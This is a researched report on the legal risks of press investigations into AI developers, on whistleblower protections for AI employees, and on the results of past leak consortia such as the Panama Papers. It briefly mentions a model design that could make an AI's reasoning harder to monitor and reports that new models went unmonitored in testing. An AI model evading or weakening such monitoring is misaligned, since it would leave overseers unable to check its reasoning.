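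The directive applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element, which a consortium's case would usually have. EU countries had until 7 May 2026 to write these protections into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but most governments acted close to the deadline or after it, so partners need to check each country's law. A serious trade secrets claim might also avoid early dismissal because it isn't manifestly unfounded.

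Companies can pressure critics without suing them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, several of which had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to stop the restructuring. According to AIWI, the subpoenas demanded all the groups' communications about Musk, details of their funding and material about California's Senate Bill 53. One group lost its insurance. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

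Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands as a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode, one of the groups, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk, but that reason doesn't explain the questions about SB 53 nearly as well.

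The subpoenas could have exposed reporters' sources, though they were not SLAPPs in the usual sense because OpenAI did not sue the groups. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said its subpoena amounted to asking for a list of every journalist and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Shield laws are written for people who gather news, so they may not cover a non-profit that helps a consortium interpret test logs. Reporters should therefore keep sources' names out of anything they send to a technical partner.

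### Switzerland and China

Swiss law kept some local reporters out of an investigation into the bank Credit Suisse. In February 2022 OCCRP, Süddeutsche Zeitung and dozens of partners published Suisse Secrets, based on leaked data about more than 18,000 of the bank's accounts. Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act sets a prison term of up to three years for anyone who passes on leaked information about a bank's customers, and it has covered journalists since 2015. The Swiss media group Tamedia stayed out because of the risk, and no other Swiss newsroom joined.

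Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to pass a Swiss business secret to a foreign organisation. It could apply to test results from frontier AI developers, several of which have offices in Zurich, although bank secrecy would not cover those results. Sharing a file with partners abroad could therefore be riskier for a Swiss reporter than printing a story about it at home.

China's secrecy laws are much harsher and less predictable. A 2023 revision of its Counter-Espionage Law expanded the definition of espionage to include obtaining documents and data related to "national security and interests", a term the law does not clearly define. A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, tightened control over "work secrets", meaning sensitive information that is not a state secret. Officials could easily apply either law to files from an AI company whose technology they consider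 strategic. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for passing an internal Communist Party document to an overseas website. An appeals court later cut the sentence to five years.

Governments can obstruct foreign consortia by threatening their local partners. When ICIJ investigated the offshore holdings of China's elite in 2013, a news organisation in mainland China withdrew after the authorities warned it not to publish. A consortium covering DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably have to work without a mainland partner. An employee who leaked either company's safety tests would risk far more than dismissal or a civil suit.

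Leaks will therefore come disproportionately from American companies, and readers could wrongly conclude that Chinese developers have fewer safety problems. Reporters can test the models that Chinese companies let anyone download, but this can correct only some of the imbalance.

### What a consortium changes

If partners in several countries hold copies of the files, a court order in one country is unlikely to end the investigation. In 2013 British officials pressed the Guardian to give up the files it had received from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. The editors destroyed their computers in London instead, knowing that colleagues had copies in the United States and Brazil. Publication abroad can also weaken an injunction. In 1988 Britain's highest court refused a permanent ban on newspapers reporting the contents of Spycatcher, a former intelligence officer's memoir,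 largely because people could already buy the book in other countries.

Partners can also share the cost of a lawsuit. If defending a case cost $3 million, for example, 50 newsrooms could cover it for $60,000 each. They rarely share costs automatically, though, so a small newsroom may run out of money without help from its larger partners. The New York Times is paying for Cole's defence, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* (2026), but a freelancer on a consortium project may have no employer to pay. The partners should agree in writing who will pay before they contact the developer. OCCRP helped start Reporters Shield, a membership fund that pays for lawyers when newsrooms are sued over their reporting.

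A developer can sue whichever partner has the weakest legal protection, as Appleby did when it chose two British newsrooms out of more than 90. Before deciding the case, a court might order that partner to hand over its emails, its notes and everything it could download from the shared database, so the developer could get this material even if it later lost. Although the United States is one of the safest places to publish a leaked memo, it can be one of the riskier places to keep the leaker's name. A consortium should therefore store the files in more than one country and keep the source's name out of the database. The few people who know the name should work where the law protects sources strongly.

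## What protects an AI employee who talks to the press

Most whistleblower laws protect an employee who reports a problem to an employer or a government, but not one who tells a reporter. A newsroom may win the right to keep its source's name secret, but the company can still find the name in its own records. In California, the company can then usually fire the source for talking to the press. British and European Union law protect some disclosures to reporters, but under conditions that an employee could easily get wrong.

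Suppose an engineer in San Francisco finds a test log showing that her company published a false result about a catastrophic risk. State law bars the company from punishing her if she sends the log to California's Attorney General, but she has no such protection if she sends it to a newspaper.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report to officials | Protection for telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
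| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | None |
| California SB 53 | Employees who deal with the gravest safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, even if legal | None |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger | None in the text |
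| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, on conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | Yes, on stricter conditions |

### California

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law. They can take it to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to run safety evaluations or attack models in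 search of weaknesses. The law also leaves out dangers that break no law.

SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, fills part of the second gap. It protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The risk must meet the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

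The best argument for SB 53 is that its rules on false statements and safety frameworks give employees more violations to report. LawAI concludes that any employee, covered or not, can now report a breach of those rules under the older Labor Code, which for the first time lets insiders correct a false safety claim, at least to officials. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their own boards every quarter.

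An employee who sues over her dismissal must show that her report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

But the act has serious limits. LawAI notes that under the act's wording, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, and a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may be too. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count as a catastrophic risk, however large it is. It is also unclear exactly who is a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and an employee may not find out which until a court rules.

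The state can fine a company up to $10,000 each time it retaliates. The act's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

Critics have called SB 53's protection illusory. San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, reported that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the bill, which had originally covered contractors, board members and every employee. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much harm a risk would cause. The newsroom compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which it found protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

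SB 53 protects some warnings made before harm occurs, although San Francisco Public Press listed it as protecting none. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a false system card. The criticism is fairer for someone like a programmer outside the safety team who thinks a legal product could kill ten people. That programmer probably has no protection, even for telling the state.

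Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the newsroom that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. None of the wider drafts would have settled whether an employee who talks to a reporter is protected, because the debate in Sacramento was mostly about who could go to the authorities and what they could report.

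Federal labour law makes one narrow exception. Employees other than supervisors may act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to reporters. A group of testers might rely on this to complain about exhausting deadlines, but it would be much less likely to protect them for leaking a log about what a model can do.

### The federal bill and its gap

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. They could report it to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

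The bill does not mention the press. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that AIWI published, proposed adding protection for public disclosure in any of three situations:

- the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
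- the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

The exception would not cover classified information. Federal employees already have something close to protection for going straight to the public, although Gitau and colleagues described such protection as unprecedented in the United States. The government fired Robert MacLean, an air marshal, for telling a reporter in 2003 that it planned to take marshals off some overnight flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it. The proposal would therefore give AI workers a more restricted version of a right that many civil servants have.

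AIWI wants other changes too. As drafted, the bill protects people who report a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and a company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. The bill also omits researchers at outside evaluation groups, who don't work for the developer or its contractors in the usual sense. An employee on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job.

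The bill is also unclear about how to treat equity, meaning shares and similar stakes in the company. According to Gitau and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court doubled only the cash half, an engineer who lost a year's work would get about $557,000, no more than she would have earned by keeping quiet. She might also lose equity from earlier years.

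The proposal has had one good chance of passing. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Koch runs AIWI, so these assessments come from people campaigning for a stronger law.

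The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A move to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). POGO reported in September that the Senate might enter negotiations with only its committee's text. Unless that text or the House bill already contained the AI protections, the negotiators would have to add them. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Congress had enacted either the original bill or the amendment.

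### Contracts, trade secrets and OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who is sure of her legal rights may still have signed a contract that appears to remove them. In US financial regulation, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by using a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against the wording of an agreement without showing that it silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues noted that one case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

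The rule could help an AI employee whose company has misled investors about safety, but only if she reports to the SEC. SB 53 similarly bars contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. The federal AI bill would prevent a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. The company could still ask staff to sign such an agreement, and AIWI wants to change that.

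Trade secret law has an equally limited exception. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a sealed court filing, but usually not disclosure to a reporter. It applies to trade secret claims, so it may not defeat a claim for breach of contract, and it does not protect someone who breaks into a computer system to get the evidence.

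OpenAI's exit agreements show that a contract can discourage former employees from speaking without ever reaching a court. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, later described the same terms to a Senate committee.

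Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million, and he told reporters it made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the Vox story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some of which bore Altman's signature.

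Within days OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign would no longer cost him the money. Press coverage had brought this about in about a week, without an order from a court or regulator. But he had refused before he knew the outcome, and colleagues with less money or more dependants might reasonably have signed.

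In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against staff who made risk-related confidential information public after other channels had failed. The following month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that some of OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

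### When European law protects a disclosure to the press

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects public disclosure. A person qualifies if they first reported to the authorities, either directly or after reporting to their employer, and got no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage. They can also skip it if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

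Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An employee in Paris or Dublin who learned that a developer had hidden such an incident could report this to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. If she meets the directive's conditions, she does not break trade secret law by disclosing what she needed to disclose. She could still be prosecuted if she committed a crime, such as hacking, to get the files.

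The three-month wait fits a consortium's schedule well. A source could report to the AI Office while reporters were still authenticating the files, and the deadline would pass long before a joint publication date. The rules are less clear about the first private conversation with a reporter. The directive defines public disclosure as putting information into the public domain, and a confidential handover does not yet do that. A source should ask a lawyer about this before handing anything over.

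British law covers a wider range of problems. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. To take it to the press, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or an official body first, or fear retaliation if she does. If no official body is responsible for the matter, it is also enough to fear that the employer would hide the evidence. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can go to the press without a prior report or either of these fears, but the first three requirements still apply.

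A researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters may be better protected when talking to a newspaper about a document than a colleague in California would be. UK law voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure, and a tribunal can award compensation without the usual cap. But the tribunal decides only afterwards whether the disclosure was reasonable, and by then the worker has probably lost the job.

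### The Halet test

Whistleblowers in Europe can also appeal to freedom of expression, as Raphaël Halet did after a court in Luxembourg fined him €1,000 for giving PwC's documents to a journalist. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023 after weighing six criteria: whether he had another way to raise the matter, whether the information was authentic, whether he acted in good faith, how much the information mattered to the public, how much harm the disclosure did, and how severe the penalty was.

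An imagined case shows how these protections might apply. Claire is an engineer at an AI developer in Paris. The company states in its system card that it tested the released model for hacking ability, but Claire finds a log showing that it tested an earlier version. Her manager tells her to drop the subject. She gives a reporter the log and two emails, six pages in all.

Claire raised the problem with her manager, which helps her, though a court might ask why she did not go to the AI Office. Halet did not have to report internally, because PwC's tax work was legal and part of its normal business, so there was no misconduct for the firm to correct. Claire's company may have broken the AI Act, which makes an official report more useful than it would have been for Halet. If she feared that the company would delete the log, she should be able to explain why.

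The log is genuine, and she checked the version numbers before handing it over. Because she checked, an honest mistake would not necessarily defeat her case. A grudge might weaken her claim to good faith, and a payment from a rival developer would damage it badly.

The court gave the most weight to disclosures of illegal conduct, less to disclosures of conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and the least to information that contributes to a public debate. Claire would have a strong case on this point because the log suggests an illegal act. Her case would be weaker if she had leaked a memo in which two colleagues disagreed about whether a legal level of risk was acceptable, but a memo like that is often the only kind of evidence available against an argument claim.

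Six pages of version numbers would embarrass the company without helping anyone build a weapon. If Claire had instead copied the whole test folder, including prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, the harm might outweigh the factors in her favour. The court would compare that harm with her penalty. In Halet's case, it considered even a small criminal fine disproportionate, partly because it could discourage other potential whistleblowers.

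Claire would probably win on these facts, but it could take years. Halet's final judgment came more than eight years after PwC dismissed him, and the court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for his costs. An engineer in San Francisco could not use the test.

### What happened to earlier sources

Antoine Deltour, the PwC auditor who copied 45,000 pages before leaving, went on trial with Halet and Édouard Perrin, the journalist who had used their documents. The first court gave Deltour a 12-month suspended prison sentence, which an appeals court cut to six months. Luxembourg's highest court overturned his conviction in January 2018. That May, an appeals court accepted him as a whistleblower for the tax documents but found him guilty of taking some internal training material, for which it imposed no sentence. The courts acquitted Perrin.

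Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, gave a BuzzFeed News reporter more than 2,000 confidential reports in which banks had flagged suspicious transactions. The reports became the basis of ICIJ's FinCEN Files in 2020. Edwards had also raised concerns through official channels. She pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose the reports, and in June 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison. Unlike MacLean, she had disclosed something that a statute specifically made secret.

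Rui Pinto, the source of Football Leaks, was an outsider who hacked into other people's systems. He gave Der Spiegel and its partners in the European Investigative Collaborations network millions of documents about the football business. Portuguese prosecutors charged him with hacking and with trying to extort an investment firm. He spent over a year in prison awaiting trial, and in September 2023 a Lisbon court gave him a four-year suspended sentence. The attempted extortion would have made it hard for him to claim good faith under the Halet test, however useful the documents were.

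Frances Haugen left Facebook before going public, worked with lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, and took her evidence to the SEC and Congress as well as to reporters. A Facebook executive told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to the Senate, but the promise did not cover her disclosures to newspapers. Facebook is not known to have sued her.

An AI employee's position would be closer to Haugen's or Halet's than to that of Edwards or Pinto, since most company files are neither state secrets nor hacked material. But these cases are a poor guide to what usually happens to sources, because they include only people whose names became public. The source of the Panama Papers has never revealed their identity, and others may have kept both their anonymity and their jobs.

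Haugen's approach of reporting to an agency as well as talking to the press is still worth copying. The report does not protect a separate conversation with a newspaper, but a company that fires the employee has to show that it did so over the conversation and not the report. California law makes this harder by presuming retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected report, though the company can rebut the presumption.

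### The dismissals of October 2026

The most recent test of these protections involves three researchers who deny talking to the press. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes.

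OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe the violations.

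OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If so, someone holding the phones could see whom the researchers had written to, even though encryption had hidden what they wrote.

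In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model and a design that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their own efforts to get several companies to limit such designs.

Their explanations differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni was negotiating with people at other companies and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He says board members and senior executives knew about the negotiations. According to Koch and his co-authors, he was told that he spoke too much to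 outside safety organisations.

In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions rumours about a board-level memo that the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

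Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without exposing the same secrets, and the researchers have their reputations to defend. But documents could test the claim of "clear policies". The written rules in force that summer, the messages themselves and any approvals from managers would show whether the researchers had broken a known rule or OpenAI had changed its mind about what it allowed.

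Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI for some of this in a letter on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, and no reply from OpenAI appears to have become public.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recounted. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which of these dismissals were retaliation,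 and colleagues who cannot tell either may keep quiet.

### Should the law protect disclosures to private groups?

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to the press or to outside safety organisations, and that there probably should not be one for disclosures to safety organisations. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire three employees (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

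There are good reasons for his view. A company could hardly keep a secret if each employee could choose an outsider to share it with. A regulator can demand further evidence, and the law can punish its staff for leaking what they learn. A small non-profit may lack both the powers and the security. A rival or a foreign spy could also pose as a worried safety group. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets applies more strongly to these disclosures than to a report to the Attorney General.

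Koch and his co-authors replied in Fortune that companies that police themselves will share what they like and hide the rest. They pointed out that OpenAI had just agreed with the White House to work with outside evaluators, and had then reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a company can invite an auditor and still object to private messages it never approved.

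Official channels often don't work. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House letter, which cited the New York Times. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Going to the state might not have helped either. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that it is unclear whether the emergency office that receives incident reports can force a company to change anything.

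A conditional right, like the one in AIWI's proposal or the EU directive, would answer much of the objection. Most employees would have to try an official channel first, which would give the company or a regulator a chance to act before any secret gets out. A court could also ask, as in Halet, whether the source disclosed more than was necessary. It would readily accept the disclosure of a memo showing that a developer had ignored a warning, but almost certainly not the disclosure of a full set of model designs.

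Even so, such a right might not have helped Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They were doing jobs that required them to talk to outsiders, under rules OpenAI was still writing, and by their own account they were not blowing the whistle. In their letter, they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which it could do without waiting for Congress.

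## What past consortium investigations achieved

Four measures are useful for judging past consortia: whether their findings were accurate, whether authorities acted, whether the law changed, and whether the change lasted. These are separate measures because accurate findings don't guarantee that any authority will act, and a law passed in response can lose its force within a few years.

### The Panama Papers after ten years

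The Panama Papers described some 214,000 offshore entities, and their main findings have held up well. In March 2026, Christoph Zollinger, a former partner at Mossack Fonseca, admitted through his lawyers in a Cologne court that he had aided tax evasion but denied founding a criminal organisation, according to GIJN's *‘True Justice is Years in the Making’*, a republished ICIJ article. ICIJ's *Impact* page reports that the court convicted him in April over a tax loss of about $15 million. But being named in the files does not prove an offence, because owning an offshore company is usually legal.

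The Panama Papers soon had political consequences. Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur David Gunnlaugsson, resigned within days, after protests over a company he and his wife had owned in the British Virgin Islands. In 2017 Pakistan's Supreme Court removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and the following year another court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The ICIJ article mentions that sentence but not his acquittal on appeal in November 2023.

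By October 2016, authorities in 16 countries had also publicly announced tax evasion investigations, according to *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2016). ICIJ's data team estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion as a direct result of the leak, which it considers an undercount because many countries don't publish what they collect. However, the known total has hardly changed for years. Transparency International's *Panama* already put it at more than $1.36 billion five years after the leak became public.

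Larger figures in the press often refer to money that governments have identified but not collected. Indian authorities have linked about $1.4 billion in undisclosed offshore investments to the Panama Papers. Al Jazeera's *Ten years since Panama Papers* reported that India had collected about $16 million, roughly 1 per cent of the sum under investigation.

In June 2024 Judge Baloisa Marquínez acquitted all 28 defendants in the criminal trial in Panama, including the law firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack. She rejected much of the electronic evidence because prosecutors had not met the rules for authenticating it and recording who had handled it, according to ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’* (2024). Carlos Barsallo, a Panamanian lawyer, called this a blunder because the authorities had taken many of those documents from the firm's offices.

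The case also had legal weaknesses that better record-keeping would not have fixed. Prosecutors accused the defendants of setting up companies that helped launder money from bribery and embezzlement abroad, including a scandal at the German company Siemens. Barsallo pointed out that Panama's money laundering law did not cover misappropriation, and that Siemens's wrongdoing was not public when the firm took on the clients involved. Panama's new president, José Raúl Mulino, welcomed the acquittals and called the Panama Papers "an international hoax". But the judge had ruled on a few specific schemes, not on the journalism. Primicias' *Fiscalía panameña apela fallo que absolvió a 28 imputados* (2024) reported that prosecutors appealed a week later.

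Documents good enough to publish may be no use in court. If a consortium published an AI developer's leaked test logs, a regulator would probably have to obtain its own copies from the company and keep careful records of them.

Some official action is less closely connected to the findings than headlines suggest. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York State $50 million, and ICIJ reported in its headline that the fine was "over Panama Papers revelations" (Cota, *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*, 2026). Law360's *Swedbank To Pay $50M Fine In Panama Papers-Linked Case* gives a narrower reason, which is that the state had accused the bank of not fully cooperating with requests for information about its relationships with Mossack Fonseca.

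Several countries changed their laws. Panama made law firms identify the real owners of the companies they serve, and the British Virgin Islands required service providers to report owners to the authorities. After New Zealand tightened its rules, the number of foreign trusts registered there fell by 75 per cent. The European Union took Panama off its tax haven blacklist in October 2026, after the country introduced new regulations and checks, according to *Panama removed from EU's tax haven 'blacklist'* (Cota, 2026).

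The Panama Papers were not the only cause of such reforms. In May 2015, eleven months before the first stories, the EU had ordered its members to set up registers of company owners. Governments had also agreed in 2014 on a standard for exchanging information about foreign bank accounts. Oxfam found that the share of offshore wealth going untaxed has fallen substantially since 2016, and researchers attribute this to information-sharing between countries. Tove Maria Ryding, a tax policy analyst, told ICIJ that the problem was already known but that the Panama Papers made some reforms "politically realistic". Her account seems the most plausible, since much of the groundwork for reform already existed.

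### What investors thought of the leak

The best statistical evidence on the Panama Papers comes from share prices. O'Donovan and his colleagues ran an event study, which compares how the shares of affected and unaffected companies move around a piece of news. If investors expected the leak to make it harder for a company to avoid tax or pay bribes, or to lead to fines, its shares should have fallen further than those of similar companies.

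The researchers started with 23,540 listed firms in 73 countries. They used software to match the names of the firms' subsidiaries and directors with names in the leaked records, allowing for differences in spelling but requiring the same country. They then examined three dates in 2016: 3 April, when the first stories appeared; 26 April, when ICIJ announced that it would publish a database; and 9 May, when it did so. For each date, they measured returns from one trading day before to three days after. A draft from 2017 gives the basic equation:

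CAR = α + β × exposure + controls + error

CAR is a firm's cumulative abnormal return, the part of its gain or loss that ordinary market movements do not explain. Exposure is 1 if the firm appeared in the leak and 0 if it did not. The controls include the firm's country and industry, so β measures how much better or worse an exposed firm did than comparable firms. In the draft, exposed firms lost about 0.7 per cent of their value relative to others, or $70 million for a company worth $10 billion.

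In the final version of their paper, O'Donovan and colleagues identified 338 exposed firms and calculated that the Panama Papers leak had erased $174 billion of their market value. The draft had estimated a loss of $135 billion across 397 firms. The first result, announced by the University of Michigan in May 2016, was a loss of $222 billion to $230 billion across 1,105 firms. It covered companies with subsidiaries in the tax havens Mossack Fonseca used, and came six days before ICIJ published the database that let the researchers look for firms by name.

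The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Exposed firms were larger than average and did more business in countries seen as corrupt, so their shares might have fallen for other reasons. But the result held when the researchers compared them with similar firms. Firms that openly had subsidiaries in tax havens but did not appear in the leak lost less. Among the exposed firms, those with a subsidiary in one of 13 countries whose current or former leaders had been named lost a further 0.9 per cent.

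The firms also seem to have changed their behaviour. The draft found that their sales in countries seen as corrupt fell 5 to 6 per cent relative to unexposed firms, and the final version confirmed that they avoided less tax. This is better evidence of an effect than a list of inquiries, because the unexposed firms give some idea of what would have happened without the leak.

The $174 billion reflects what investors expected at the time, not penalties anyone collected, and investors may have been wrong about the fines. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study for an AI developer, because a leak about one company would give them one share price at most, and any other news that week could explain a fall.

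### Reforms that did not last

The Pandora Papers of 2021 exposed more of the offshore industry, including trusts in the US state of South Dakota. Much of what the files revealed was legal, so governments would have had to change the law to stop it. In October 2026 ICIJ published a review of what had become of some of their promises. *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (Medina, 2026) reports that a handful had become law, but many more had stalled or been weakened or dropped.

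Supporters of New York's LLC Transparency Act wanted a public database naming the people behind limited liability companies, which own many of the state's rented homes. Legislators removed the database before the law took effect in January 2026, and by then the law no longer applied to most of the companies that campaigners had wanted to expose. Lina Rénique-Poole, who helps tenants in Brooklyn, told ICIJ that it "hasn't made that much of a difference". Members of Congress proposed making lawyers, art dealers and trust companies check foreign clients who wanted to move money through the American financial system. ICIJ reported that the Senate blocked the bill.

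Authorities may still act on individual cases. In June 2026 Cyprus's anti-corruption watchdog referred former president Nicos Anastasiades to prosecutors for alleged abuse of power (Starkman, 2026, *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors*). ICIJ files the story under the Pandora Papers, though the referral does not establish his guilt.

The United States went furthest in reversing a reform, the Corporate Transparency Act. In September 2020, ICIJ and its partners published the FinCEN Files, based on bank reports that Natalie Edwards had leaked from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Many of the suspicious transactions they described involved companies whose real owners were hidden. Just over three months later, Congress enacted the law, which required companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. The House of Representatives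 had already passed a version of the bill in October 2019, so the investigation probably helped the campaign for the law without starting it.

The reporting rules began on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies through an interim rule, which it made permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already supplied, so a future government would have to collect it again to restore the register.

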